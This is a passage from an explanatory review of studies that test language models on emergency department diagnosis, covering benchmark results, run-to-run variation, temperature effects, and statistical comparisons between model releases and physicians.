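Her remaining complaint was that the ED team, rather than the model, had done most of the work, including interviewing and examining patients, choosing tests and deciding who should be seen first. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, largely agrees. He told Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), that the study's basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance "holds with real clinical data" and isn't produced by the way vignettes are written. He doesn't think this shows that deploying a model would improve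 care. He thinks models are good at combining information that a physician has gathered but bad at much of the gathering, and he sees them as a second check that could warn a doctor who is heading in the wrong direction.

That narrower claim seems justified, because the experiment used unedited notes and the answers, unlike those of published cases, could not have been in the model's training data.

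In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study does not report which patients the model fails on. A good average could hide errors concentrated among elderly patients, people who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms. In the same reaction, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London praised the blinded comparison but doubted that results from Boston apply well to a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London ED. Faisal has an interest in this point because he leads a project to build a European medical model, but the point is fair.

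The study tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and had replaced long before the study appeared. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. They also stress that both the models and the doctors worked from text alone, whereas a doctor in the ED can see that a patient is grey and sweating. The researchers' wording became more cautious by the time the study appeared in *Science*, where the title no longer called the model's performance "superhuman", as the 2024 preprint's title had.

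### Working from the record at admission

For EarlyDx, Li and colleagues tested newer models on far more patients, with a test set of 6,975 visits. Each model received the patient's record as it stood when the hospital decided to admit them, and had to list the diagnoses that staff had recorded for the ED visit. One clinician also did this task for 1,000 randomly chosen visits, using the same text.

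The results depend on two measures. Recall is the share of the recorded diagnoses that the model listed, and precision is the share of the model's listed diagnoses that match a recorded one. A long list tends to raise recall and lower precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The middle columns of the table below count only diagnoses that the evidence at admission fully supported. The right-hand columns cover six dangerous conditions: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding.

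| | Diagnoses listed per visit | Recall | Precision | Recall, dangerous conditions | Precision, dangerous conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4 | 77% | 27% | 75% | 25–28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 83% | 17% | 85% | 25–28% |
| Clinician | 2.6 | 68% | 20% | 78% | 44% |
| Small model trained on EarlyDx | 1.2 | 54% | 48% | 54% | 78% |

Both commercial models found more of the recorded diagnoses than the clinician did, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that the clinician had the highest recall. The comparison is rough because it rests on one clinician and a different sample of visits.

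The low precision overstates how often the models were wrong. Hospital staff recorded only about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, the ones billed at the end. If a doctor rightly considered a pulmonary embolism and a scan then ruled it out, the embolism was not in the reference list, so mentioning it lowered a model's score, and the clinician's too.

The clinician was clearly more selective than Claude about dangerous conditions. In a random sample of 200 visits, Claude raised one of the six conditions in 46 visits, while the staff had recorded such a condition in 14 of the 200. At its reported recall, Claude would have caught about 12 of those 14 cases. A doctor with the clinician's rates would have caught about 11, with roughly 25 warnings. Claude would therefore have caught about one more patient but given about 20 more warnings. Whether the, extra warnings are justified depends on what each one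 leads to. A glance at the chart takes almost no time, but a CT scan costs money and exposes the patient to radiation.

A hospital could prompt the models to keep their lists short, but doing so lowered recall in the researchers' test. The researchers showed the models five examples of short, well-supported lists, which cut GPT-5.5's lists from 3.4 diagnoses per visit to 2.2 and Claude's from 5.8 to 2.8. Claude's precision rose from 17% to 28%, but its recall fell from 83% to 68%. GPT-5.5 gained only three points of precision, which in an ED does not justify losing 18 points of recall.

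The small model in the table is a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the researchers trained on 113,814 other visits to the same hospital. It had the best F1 score, 0.51, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5. Despite this, it missed nearly half of the dangerous conditions, and more heart attacks and strokes than any of the other three models. Training had led it to list about as many diagnoses as the hospital's staff did, so it left out conditions that nobody had yet confirmed.

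The clinician did not share the models' difficulty with diagnoses that have to be inferred. Li and colleagues report that the clinician found 48% of these and 45% of the diagnoses spelled out in the record. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 68% overall recall in the same study, so the clinician may differ less from the models than they suggest.

EarlyDx also partly answers Xing's question about who is at risk, because every system did steadily worse as patient age increased. Older people tend to have more illnesses at once and less typical symptoms, and they make up a large share of emergency admissions.

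The test probably understates what a model could do with a complete ED record. Only 16% of the visits had laboratory results in the text, because most results were time-stamped at or after admission. A doctor making the decision would often have had at least some of these results.

### When the model has to choose the tests

EDBench-CP most closely resembles diagnosis in an ED. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it from 9,302 real visits for chest pain that ended in admission, and describe it in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*. The model starts with only the triage record and the history available on arrival. It can then request an examination, an electrocardiogram, a blood test or a scan, one at a time. Each request has a price, and the model receives the patient's actual result if the hospital did that test. After at most 20 steps, the model has to give a diagnosis.

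The complete record of the 58-year-old man with pain spreading to his back includes a normal chest CT. To get that result in EDBench-CP, a model would have to consider aortic dissection, decide that the risk justified a scan, and order one. If it stopped after a normal electrocardiogram and one normal troponin result, it would not receive the CT result.

Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 400 of the visits. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide that the researchers had adjusted to match a physician's marks. A 4 or 5 counted as correct. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct in about half the cases.

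In 139 of the 400 visits, the main diagnosis was a heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, collapsed lung or cardiac tamponade (fluid pressing on the heart). The best model missed 34 of these (24%) and the worst missed 63 (45%). These rates, the kind of figure Panthagani wanted, are high. However, some of the misses were less dangerous than they sound, because the scoring guide counts an answer as a miss even if it named a related condition that an ED would treat similarly.

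Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average score, but an older, less accurate Qwen model missed fewer of the dangerous conditions.

The researchers also had each model diagnose the same patients from the arrival information alone and, separately, from the complete set of results. With only the arrival information, all ten models scored about the same. With the complete results, they all did much better, and the differences between them roughly doubled. When the models had to choose the tests themselves, most achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of that improvement. Studies that give a model the complete record, as Hoppe and colleagues did in Munich, therefore probably overstate how well it would do if it had to direct the investigation itself.

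In many of the errors, the models based the diagnosis on one test result. Troponin can take hours to rise after a heart attack, so doctors repeat the test. When the models missed a heart attack, they had typically checked about one of the three available troponin results. They also treated a normal troponin as proof that the heart was not the cause. After ruling out the heart, they often failed to order the CT scan that would have shown an embolism or a dissection.

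Better test ordering would not fix every failure, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed when it received all the results at once.

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, did the same task. After the researchers removed careless submissions, such as those completed in under 30 seconds, 307 cases remained. The table compares the physicians' results with those of four of the models on those cases.

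| | Average score (1 to 5) | Dangerous conditions missed | Typical cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | 24.8% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | 22.4% | $379 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.04 | 23.2% | $374 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.68 | 49.6% | $123 |
| Four physicians | 2.70 | 33.6% | $613 |

The comparison shows that a miss rate of 25% is not obviously worse than what doctors would achieve on the same artificial task. The physicians' miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, but each of them saw different patients. They also read machine-translated notes about patients in a foreign health system and could not speak to any of them, so the results do not establish that Qwen is a better emergency doctor. The researchers call the comparison a first step and plan a larger one with several hospitals.

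EDBench-CP can also be unfair to the models because it can only replay tests that the hospital did. If a model orders a reasonable test that the Boston team skipped, it is charged for the test but gets no result, which shows only that the team didn't think the test necessary. The benchmark was run only on open-weight models, so it has no result for ChatGPT.

EDBench-CP, EarlyDx and the Boston experiment are not fully independent of one another, because all three use patients from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. EDBench-CP and EarlyDx draw on its records through the research database MIMIC-IV, and Brodeur and colleagues did their experiment there. Faisal's doubt about Boston patients therefore applies to all three. They also include only admitted patients, so their results may not hold for the majority of ED patients, who go home. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED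 patients* describes a study that followed walk-in patients, but the study enrolled only 32 adults and tested a model from 2023.

### Revising a diagnosis as results arrive

An emergency diagnosis changes during the visit, so a model also has to revise its answer well. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which models worked through about 20 cases over several rounds. Between the early and late rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven wrong diagnoses and abandoned three correct ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none and abandoned six. The test had too few cases to rank the models reliably, but nearly every model abandoned at least a few correct diagnoses.

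Showing a model its earlier answer can make its next one less accurate. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would soon need a ventilator, and to update the estimate as the patient's condition changed. They tested the models with and without the previous estimate. In the main model they studied, including the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

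When they then raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and kept the patient's data the same, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. These were fairly small open-weight models and the patients were not in an ED, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ChatGPT, but the mechanism could, because a chatbot processes the whole conversation each time it answers. A doctor who wants a fresh opinion after the scan comes back would do better to start a new conversation than to add the result to the old one.

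### The newest models

Researchers have tested the commercial models from the second half of 2026 mainly on cases from outside the ED. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), models question a simulated patient and use tools to investigate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, compared with an average of 73.6% across 31 models.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 completed a full assessment much less often than they reached the correct diagnosis. Opus 5 asked 90% of the essential questions but completed the required investigations in only 44% of the cases, and it met every requirement in 29%. Opus 5.5 had almost the same overall result. The gap between diagnosis and investigation was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, which diagnosed 84.4% of the cases correctly but completed the required investigations in only 8.7%.

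A correct diagnosis made without the necessary tests may be a lucky guess, which can be dangerous in an ED. If a model correctly diagnoses reflux in a man with chest pain but never checks his aorta, it would miss an aortic tear in another patient with the same symptoms. An evaluation that scores only the final diagnosis would still give the model full marks for the first case.

Results from primary care are more favourable to the chatbots. On the 149 cases in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its diagnostic work-up, OpenAI's GPT 80.5, Google's Gemini 72.1 and physicians 66.9. Opus was rated poor or very poor on 4.7% of its cases, compared with 20.7% for the physicians. This study and *KlinikeBench* scored the work-up differently, which may explain much of the contrast between their results.

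Based on these figures, current models would probably beat o1's 67.1% on the Boston triage notes, though by an unknown margin. Some of the patients o1 misdiagnosed may have had conditions that nobody could identify from a triage note, and a better model would miss those too.

### Too many tests, or too few

Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, warns in *AI in the Emergency Department* that a longer list of possible diagnoses might broaden a doctor's thinking but could also lead to needless tests, over-treatment and extra work. Warnings like the 46 that Claude gave in 200 EarlyDx visits could have this effect, particularly if doctors feel obliged to investigate any dangerous condition the software puts in writing.

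The evidence is mixed on how models perform when they have to order the tests themselves. In EDBench-CP, the most accurate model was also among the cheapest, and every model in the physician comparison typically spent less than the physicians did. Wu and colleagues attribute the physicians' spending to defensive medicine, which means ordering tests as protection against blame. Some models wasted money by repeatedly ordering a test after the system had reported that no result existed. In cases where the medical model Hulu-Med ran out of steps, two-thirds of its requests were such repeats, most often for CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels.

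Low spending can also reflect poor judgement. The same models stopped after one troponin result and failed to order scans that would have found an embolism. A model's average cost can look reasonable even if it orders too many tests for low-risk patients and too few for those in danger.

A model that suggests dangerous diagnoses too readily might also persuade doctors to admit patients unnecessarily. EDBench-CP can't show whether this happens, because the models did not have to decide whether to admit anyone. The hospital had also admitted every patient in the benchmark, so there were no cases of patients sent home whom a model might have wrongly recommended admitting.

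## Different answers from the same model to the same case

Run-to-run variation means differences between the answers that one unchanged model gives to the same input. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in the syncope unit* (2026), van Zanten, Boel and colleagues report finding it by accident while testing GPT-5 on patients whom Dutch family doctors had referred to hospital clinics after a blackout. They had planned to run each case once, but someone ran one case twice and got different answers, so they changed the protocol to five runs per case.

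Given the history, examination, electrocardiogram and a standing test for 54 patients who had blacked out, GPT-5 ranked the right diagnosis first in all five runs for 22 patients, in only some runs for 13, and in none for 19. For 15 of those 19, it gave the same wrong diagnosis every time. Some of these errors may be forgivable, because after 18 months of follow-up the expert panel classed 13 of the 54 blackouts as unexplained, and a model that named any cause for them was marked wrong.

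The variation sometimes mattered clinically. GPT-5's leading diagnosis changed between runs for 17 patients. For eight of them, the diagnosis was a heart problem in some runs and something else, such as an ordinary faint, in others.

Run-to-run variation can also look like a change in the model. If a chatbot's leading diagnosis for the same note is reflux in March and heart attack in June, the vendor may have replaced the model, or the same model may produce both answers. The hospital can't tell which from two answers alone. It first needs to know how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same note.

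### Why the answers vary

When a model gives different answers to the same case, the main cause is usually that it samples tokens at random. Models that reason before answering sample thousands of tokens before they name a diagnosis, and hospitals often can't reduce the randomness. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), which tests models on hospital records, reports that the programming interfaces for Claude and GPT-5.6 do not accept a temperature setting, which controls randomness, when reasoning is on.

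At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same note should always produce the same answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) was an early study of how much the answers vary in practice. This variation comes from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

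A vendor's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can get slightly different scores in different batches, even when the computation is exactly repeatable for a given batch. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that gives varying server load as the primary reason for such differences. The answer a doctor gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

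Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). If "reflux" and "heart attack" have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model lists first, and the rest of the answer depends on which comes first. At temperatures above 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences hardly changed token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers varied less because they contain fewer tokens.

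Engineers can remove this source of variation with server software whose results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software, which runs about 34% slower on average. Repeatable output is easier to get from a small model on one's own computers. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that always taking the top-scoring token gave exactly repeatable output on their local set-up.

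### The GPT-4o temperature experiment

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of temperature on emergency cases, in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*. They took four difficult cases from a training course for emergency doctors and tested a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o at five temperatures from 0 to 1. At each temperature, they gave it each case 250 times with the physical examination findings and 250 times without them, for a total of 10,000 outputs. GPT-4o had to list exactly three diagnoses each time. The table shows how often its leading diagnosis was right at temperatures 0 and 1.

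| Case | With examination, temperature 0 | With examination, temperature 1 | Without examination, temperature 0 | Without examination, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Myxedema coma (severe thyroid failure) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection around the brain) | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Ascending cholangitis (infected bile ducts) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
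| Average | 100% | 89.4% | 50% | 48% |

When GPT-4o was given the examination findings, raising the temperature made it less accurate, mostly because of the cholangitis case. In 74 of the 250 runs of that case at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o listed another diagnosis first, and in 53 it left out cholangitis. Across 250 runs of a case, it named an average of 4.5 different conditions at a temperature of 0 and 26 at a temperature of 1. Every list had three entries, so the minimum was three, and even at 0 the lists varied between runs for most cases.

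Without the examination findings, temperature made little difference to average accuracy. GPT-4o missed cholangitis in all 1,250 runs and never listed it among its top three diagnoses. This is unsurprising, because the missing findings included the patient's yellow skin and tender upper abdomen. The remaining details described a confused, vomiting 81-year-old woman. For myxedema coma, a higher temperature helped slightly, because GPT-4o's top-scoring answer was wrong and random draws occasionally produced the right one.

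Jarrett and colleagues recommend low temperatures for clinical uses that need reliability. That is sensible where the temperature can be adjusted, but four cases are too few to show how much it would improve accuracy on ordinary patients, however many times the researchers ran them. The experiment also did not cover reasoning models. On other medical tasks, temperature has often made little difference to accuracy, and on some radiology cases accuracy rose slightly as temperature increased.

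A low temperature can also make a bad answer more consistent. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave GPT-4o mini urgent symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what the person should do. With one of the two prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of runs that matched the most common answer from 44% to 91%. At both settings, every run recommended an action that was not urgent enough. Harada had told the model to answer as a layperson, so the result is weak evidence about the advice a doctor would get.

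### Small changes in the wording of a note

A model may give different diagnoses for two notes that mean the same thing, even if it always gives the same answer to identical text. If one doctor writes "SOB" and another writes "short of breath", the model receives different tokens and computes different scores. Running one version of the note many times won't reveal this. A better test is to write several versions with the same meaning, run each one repeatedly, and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

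*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in ED triage, used a similar comparison. The researchers ran 499 vignettes twice through Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 0, and the urgency level changed in two of them (0.4%). If changing the patient's gender in the note changes the level much more often than that, chance is an unlikely explanation. The 0.4% baseline is approximate because the researchers measured it on a different online service from the one they used for the main Gemini test.

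Translating a case changes its wording much more than rephrasing it in the same language. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-5 scored about the same on clinical vignettes in English and Polish, while some other models did clearly better in English. When the researchers ran GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 a second time, the results varied little between runs compared with the main differences between languages.

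A model can give the same answer each time a question is reworded and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, a small model from Google, chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings for 77 of 200 medical exam questions.

### Repeated runs of newer models

Few studies have tested 2026 models repeatedly on ED diagnosis. The closest large test is in *ClinSeekAgent*, where GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,800 questions about hospital and ED records five times. Some questions asked for diagnoses, and others asked for the next laboratory test or the risk of death, for example. When the researchers supplied the relevant records in the prompt, the overall score stayed between 57.3 and 57.8 out of 100, but the score on about 15% of individual questions changed at least once in the five runs. The answer changed on 25%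 of questions, since a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its score.

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* describes three rounds of tests on 54 cases. GPT-5.1's average score put it in the middle tier, but its scores varied between rounds about twice as much as those of the next most variable model. On one case, its scores differed by 11 points out of 15.

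Results for ED triage vary widely. Using records from a German ED, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) found substantial variability between runs in 23% of cases, far above the 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash (*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that 94% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 pairs of answers to patients' questions about respiratory problems were clinically consistent, compared with 85% for Grok 4.1. A hospital would have to measure the variation on its own task, with its own model and settings.

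Doctors' answers vary too. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, ChatGPT 5.2 read each electrocardiogram five times, and five emergency specialists each read it once. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.49 between ChatGPT's readings, 0.24 between Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.40 between the specialists'. The comparison favours the models because it sets one model's repeated readings against those of five different people. A fairer test would have each specialist read the same electrocardiograms again weeks later.

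### How far two runs can differ by chance

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 cases, and that every run is independent. On any one case, the chance that one run is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Two runs of the unchanged model would therefore disagree on about 42 of the 100 cases, on average. Each disagreement is equally likely to move the difference between the two totals up or down by one, so the standard deviation of that difference is √42, or about 6.5 points. The totals would differ by seven points or more about a third of the time, and by 13 or more about one time in twenty. A hospital could see its chatbot fall from 73 correct diagnoses to 66 by chance alone.

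This example is a worst case for a model with 70% accuracy. Real models get some cases right every time and others wrong every time, and those cases contribute no disagreements. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on 50 telephone-triage notes. It was right every time on 28 notes and wrong every time on 12. Its accuracy averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between runs. If it had had the same 66% chance of being right on every note, the standard deviation would have been 6.7 points.

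Answers also varied between runs in a test of diagnosis in primary care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* reports two runs of Doctorina, a clinical AI system, on the same 150 cases. Its leading diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other on 22 of them. The table converts the published results to a test of 100 cases.

| | Cases on which two runs disagree | Standard deviation of the difference in totals |
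|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 70% chance | 42 | 6.5 |
| Doctorina, primary care | 15 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5, blackout patients | 13 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, telephone triage | about 6 | about 2.4 |

The second column compares two runs at a time and counts only changes between right and wrong answers. Studies often report how many cases changed at least once in several runs, which gives a higher figure that rises with the number of runs. For GPT-5 and the blackout patients, 24% of cases changed at least once in five runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for pairs of runs, because it can be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs.

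Technical failures can add to the difference between runs. Doctorina's second run scored 4.2 points higher than its first on the diagnostic work-up, a statistically significant gap. When the researchers left out cases in which either run had failed to produce a valid output, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

### What averaging several runs can fix

Averaging repeated runs reduces the random part of a test score. If a hospital runs its 100 cases five times on each occasion and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls from 6.5 points to 6.5/√5, or 2.9.

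Running a model more times on the same cases doesn't make up for having few patients. If a model is always right on 70% of patients and always wrong on the rest, every run on the same 100 cases gives the same score, but scores across different random samples of 100 patients would vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Averaging over runs also doesn't correct consistent errors or faulty reference diagnoses.

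Averaging test scores also doesn't help a doctor who runs a note once and sees one answer. To help that doctor, the software would have to run the note several times and show the most common diagnosis. This improves accuracy on cases where the model is usually right and reduces it where the model is usually wrong. If each run has a 70% chance of being right, at least three of five runs will be right 84% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the figure is 32%.

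The two effects can cancel out. GPT-5 was right in at least three of five runs for 27 of the 54 blackout patients (50%), while its single runs were right 51% of the time. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* found that a vote over ten runs raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 94 cases from 49% to 55%, but did not significantly improve GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

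In this study, GPT-5 was more often right about blackout patients when its leading diagnosis stayed the same across runs. It gave the same leading diagnosis all five times for 37 patients and was right for 22 of them (59%). For the 17 patients whose leading diagnosis changed, a third of the runs were right. A doctor who reruns a note and gets a different diagnosis has good reason to distrust both answers, but getting the same diagnosis five times doesn't show that it is correct.

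## Differences between named releases of a model

Newer releases usually diagnose more accurately than older ones, but how much better they do depends heavily on the test, and on some tests an older release does better. Even a release with a higher overall score normally gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. A hospital that compares only overall scores won't find out how many such cases there are, or which ones.

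### Thirteen OpenAI models and 30 patients

In *Preliminary evaluation of ChatGPT model iterations in emergency department diagnostics*, Wang, Shue and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison on ED patients. In September 2024 they gave the 30 Dutch cases that ten Berg and colleagues had collected to all 13 GPT models they could reach through OpenAI's API. These were two versions of GPT-3.5, five of GPT-4, four of GPT-4o and two of o1.

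Each model received the doctor's first note, without laboratory results, and had to rank three diagnoses. The researchers ran every case three times at a temperature of 0.7, so each model produced 90 lists. They scored the lists by keyword, accepting synonyms. Then they repeated the experiment with a prompt that also asked for the reasoning behind the diagnoses.

Top-three accuracy did not rise with newer releases. With the simpler prompt, an old version of GPT-3.5 scored 80.0% (72 of 90 lists), chatgpt-4o-latest 78.9% (71) and o1-preview 74.4% (67), so the three models performed about equally well. Leading-diagnosis accuracy rose from 47.8% for the other version of GPT-3.5 to 60.0% for both chatgpt-4o-latest and o1-preview.

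Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at putting the right diagnosis first, and that GPT-3.5 is still useful where a doctor wants broad coverage. The second conclusion doesn't follow. When the models gave three diagnoses, GPT-3.5 included the right one about as often as the newer models did, which is no reason to prefer it, and a list of three is too short to count as broad coverage.

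The rise was also uneven. The GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024 put the right diagnosis first in 45.6% of its lists, slightly less than GPT-3.5, while the August 2024 snapshot did so in 56.7%. The gap between these two snapshots, three months apart, was almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the best models in the study. A paper that reports a GPT-4o result without naming the snapshot therefore omits important information. One of the two top scorers, chatgpt-4o-latest, is an alias, so a researcher who used the same name a few months later might have tested a different model.

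The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the release. When the researchers asked for reasoning, the May snapshot rose to 56.7% and chatgpt-4o-latest to 67.8%. The o1 models did not improve, probably because they already reason before they answer. With this prompt, chatgpt-4o-latest led GPT-3.5 by about 20 points instead of 12. A hospital that changes its model and its prompt on the same day will struggle to tell which change affected the results.

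An earlier study, *Accuracy Evaluation of GPT-Assisted Differential Diagnosis in Emergency Department* (Shah-Mohammadi and Finkelstein, 2024), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using notes from the first 24 hours after patients entered the ED. GPT-4 was slightly better at naming the affected body system, such as the lungs or the heart. Both models were inconsistent at naming the more specific disease category.

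### The patients whom every release got wrong

In 13 of the 30 Dutch cases, the health professionals in the original study had put the wrong diagnosis first. Wang and colleagues looked at these difficult cases separately, using the prompt that asked for reasoning. The best model, chatgpt-4o-latest, put the right diagnosis first in 15 of its 39 lists for these cases (38.5%). Its overall score with that prompt implies that it did so in 46 of its 51 lists for the other 17 cases.

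A score of 38.5% is low, but these were by definition cases that the professionals got wrong. A second opinion that corrects a third of a doctor's mistakes could be useful if it seldom leads the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. In the difficult cases, newer GPT-4o models tended to rank the right diagnosis first more often than GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4 did, but they didn't tend to include it in the top three more often.

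Three of the difficult cases involved patients with pneumonia whose notes said they had no fever or chills. Nearly every model left pneumonia off its list of diagnoses. When the researchers deleted those phrases and added a body temperature of 39 °C, chatgpt-4o-latest listed pneumonia for all three patients.

Fever makes pneumonia more likely, so the model correctly moved it up the list, but it was wrong to drop pneumonia from the top three when fever was absent. Wang and colleagues point out that older people, infants and patients with weak immune systems can have pneumonia without fever, and that common painkillers can suppress a fever. The edit replaced a negative finding with a strong positive one, so it doesn't show whether the model would have listed pneumonia if the note hadn't mentioned fever. The researchers also tested this edit on only one model.

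Comparing releases can miss errors like these. If every version fails on the same patients, those patients don't affect the difference in accuracy between versions, and the hospital may assume that an upgrade has fixed a weakness that is still there. In these cases the doctors had also ranked another diagnosis above the correct one, so the chatbot would have been least helpful when they needed it.

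### Whether the improvement would hold for other patients

The rise from 47.8% to 60.0% is a difference of 11 lists out of 90. Wang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (adjusted *p* < 0.01), but their test doesn't measure what a hospital would want to know.

The study used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the measurements behind them. Here the measurements were the scores from three runs of each model. The test therefore shows whether the newer model would probably score higher again on the same 30 patients, but not whether it would do so on 30 others. If each model gave the same answers in all three of its runs, the scores would have no spread, and a difference of a single patient would look overwhelmingly significant.

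The comparisons between the two prompts show the same problem. The table gives the number of lists, out of 90, in which each GPT-4o model put the right diagnosis first.

| Model | Diagnoses only | With reasoning | Gain | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 41 | 51 | 10 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 49 | 54 | 5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 51 | 56 | 5 | 0.14 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 54 | 61 | 7 | 0.07 |

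A gain of five lists was significant for one model but not for another, and a gain of seven was not significant, because the three runs happened to vary by different amounts. The researchers also ran one such test for each of the 13 models without adjusting for the number of tests. If asking for reasoning had no effect on any model and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about half the time. The improvement in all four GPT-4o models is better evidence of an effect.

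For generalizing to other patients, the sample size is 30, not 90. With 30 patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 75% for a score of 60%, and roughly 31% to 65% for a score of 47.8%. The large overlap between these intervals doesn't rule out a difference between the models, because both diagnosed the same patients and a paired comparison can detect smaller differences.

A rough paired comparison isn't encouraging either. Twelve points on 30 patients is about four patients. Suppose that the newer model was right about four patients whom the older one got wrong, and that the reverse never happened. If the models were really equally good, each of those four differences would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all four falling the same way would be

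2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.125

or one in eight. If the newer model also got some patients wrong whom the older one got right, the evidence would be weaker still. This treats each patient as simply right or wrong and so ignores some information in the repeated runs, but it gives a fair idea of how little 30 patients can show.

Wang and colleagues calculated afterwards that their study had about 80% power to detect a difference of 20 points, meaning it would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. This figure is correct only if the 90 lists are independent, as if they came from 90 different patients. With 30 independent lists per model, the power would be about 35%. The repeated runs and the pairing both increase power, so the true figure is probably between 35% and 80%.

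The researchers acknowledge that 30 cases may be too few to generalise from. Their result fits the wider evidence that models have improved since GPT-3.5, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the improvement or the order of models that scored within a few points of one another.

### Cases that are too easy to separate two releases

Adding patients to a study does little to distinguish releases that diagnose nearly all of them correctly. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (Kilci, Okyay and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and an emergency physician on 100 short emergency cases with clear diagnostic criteria, written by three specialists in Turkey. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, diagnosed 97% correctly. GPT-4o and o3-mini, released in May 2024 and January 2025, each diagnosed 99% correctly. The physician scored 92%.

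GPT-4 made only three mistakes on these cases, so even a perfect successor could correct only three. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all three would go in the same direction one time in four by chance. Because of this ceiling effect, no model could have shown a statistically significant improvement over GPT-4 on these cases.

Scores this high also depend more on grading than on medical skill. GPT-4o's only mistake was to name acute heart failure when the panel's answer was pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which heart failure very often causes. Another panel might have accepted the answer and given GPT-4o a perfect score.

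Kilci and colleagues also asked the models which test a doctor should order first, which was a harder question. GPT-4 chose correctly in 80% of cases, GPT-4o in 87% and o3-mini in 89%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the scores were far enough below 100% that one model could have done clearly better than another.

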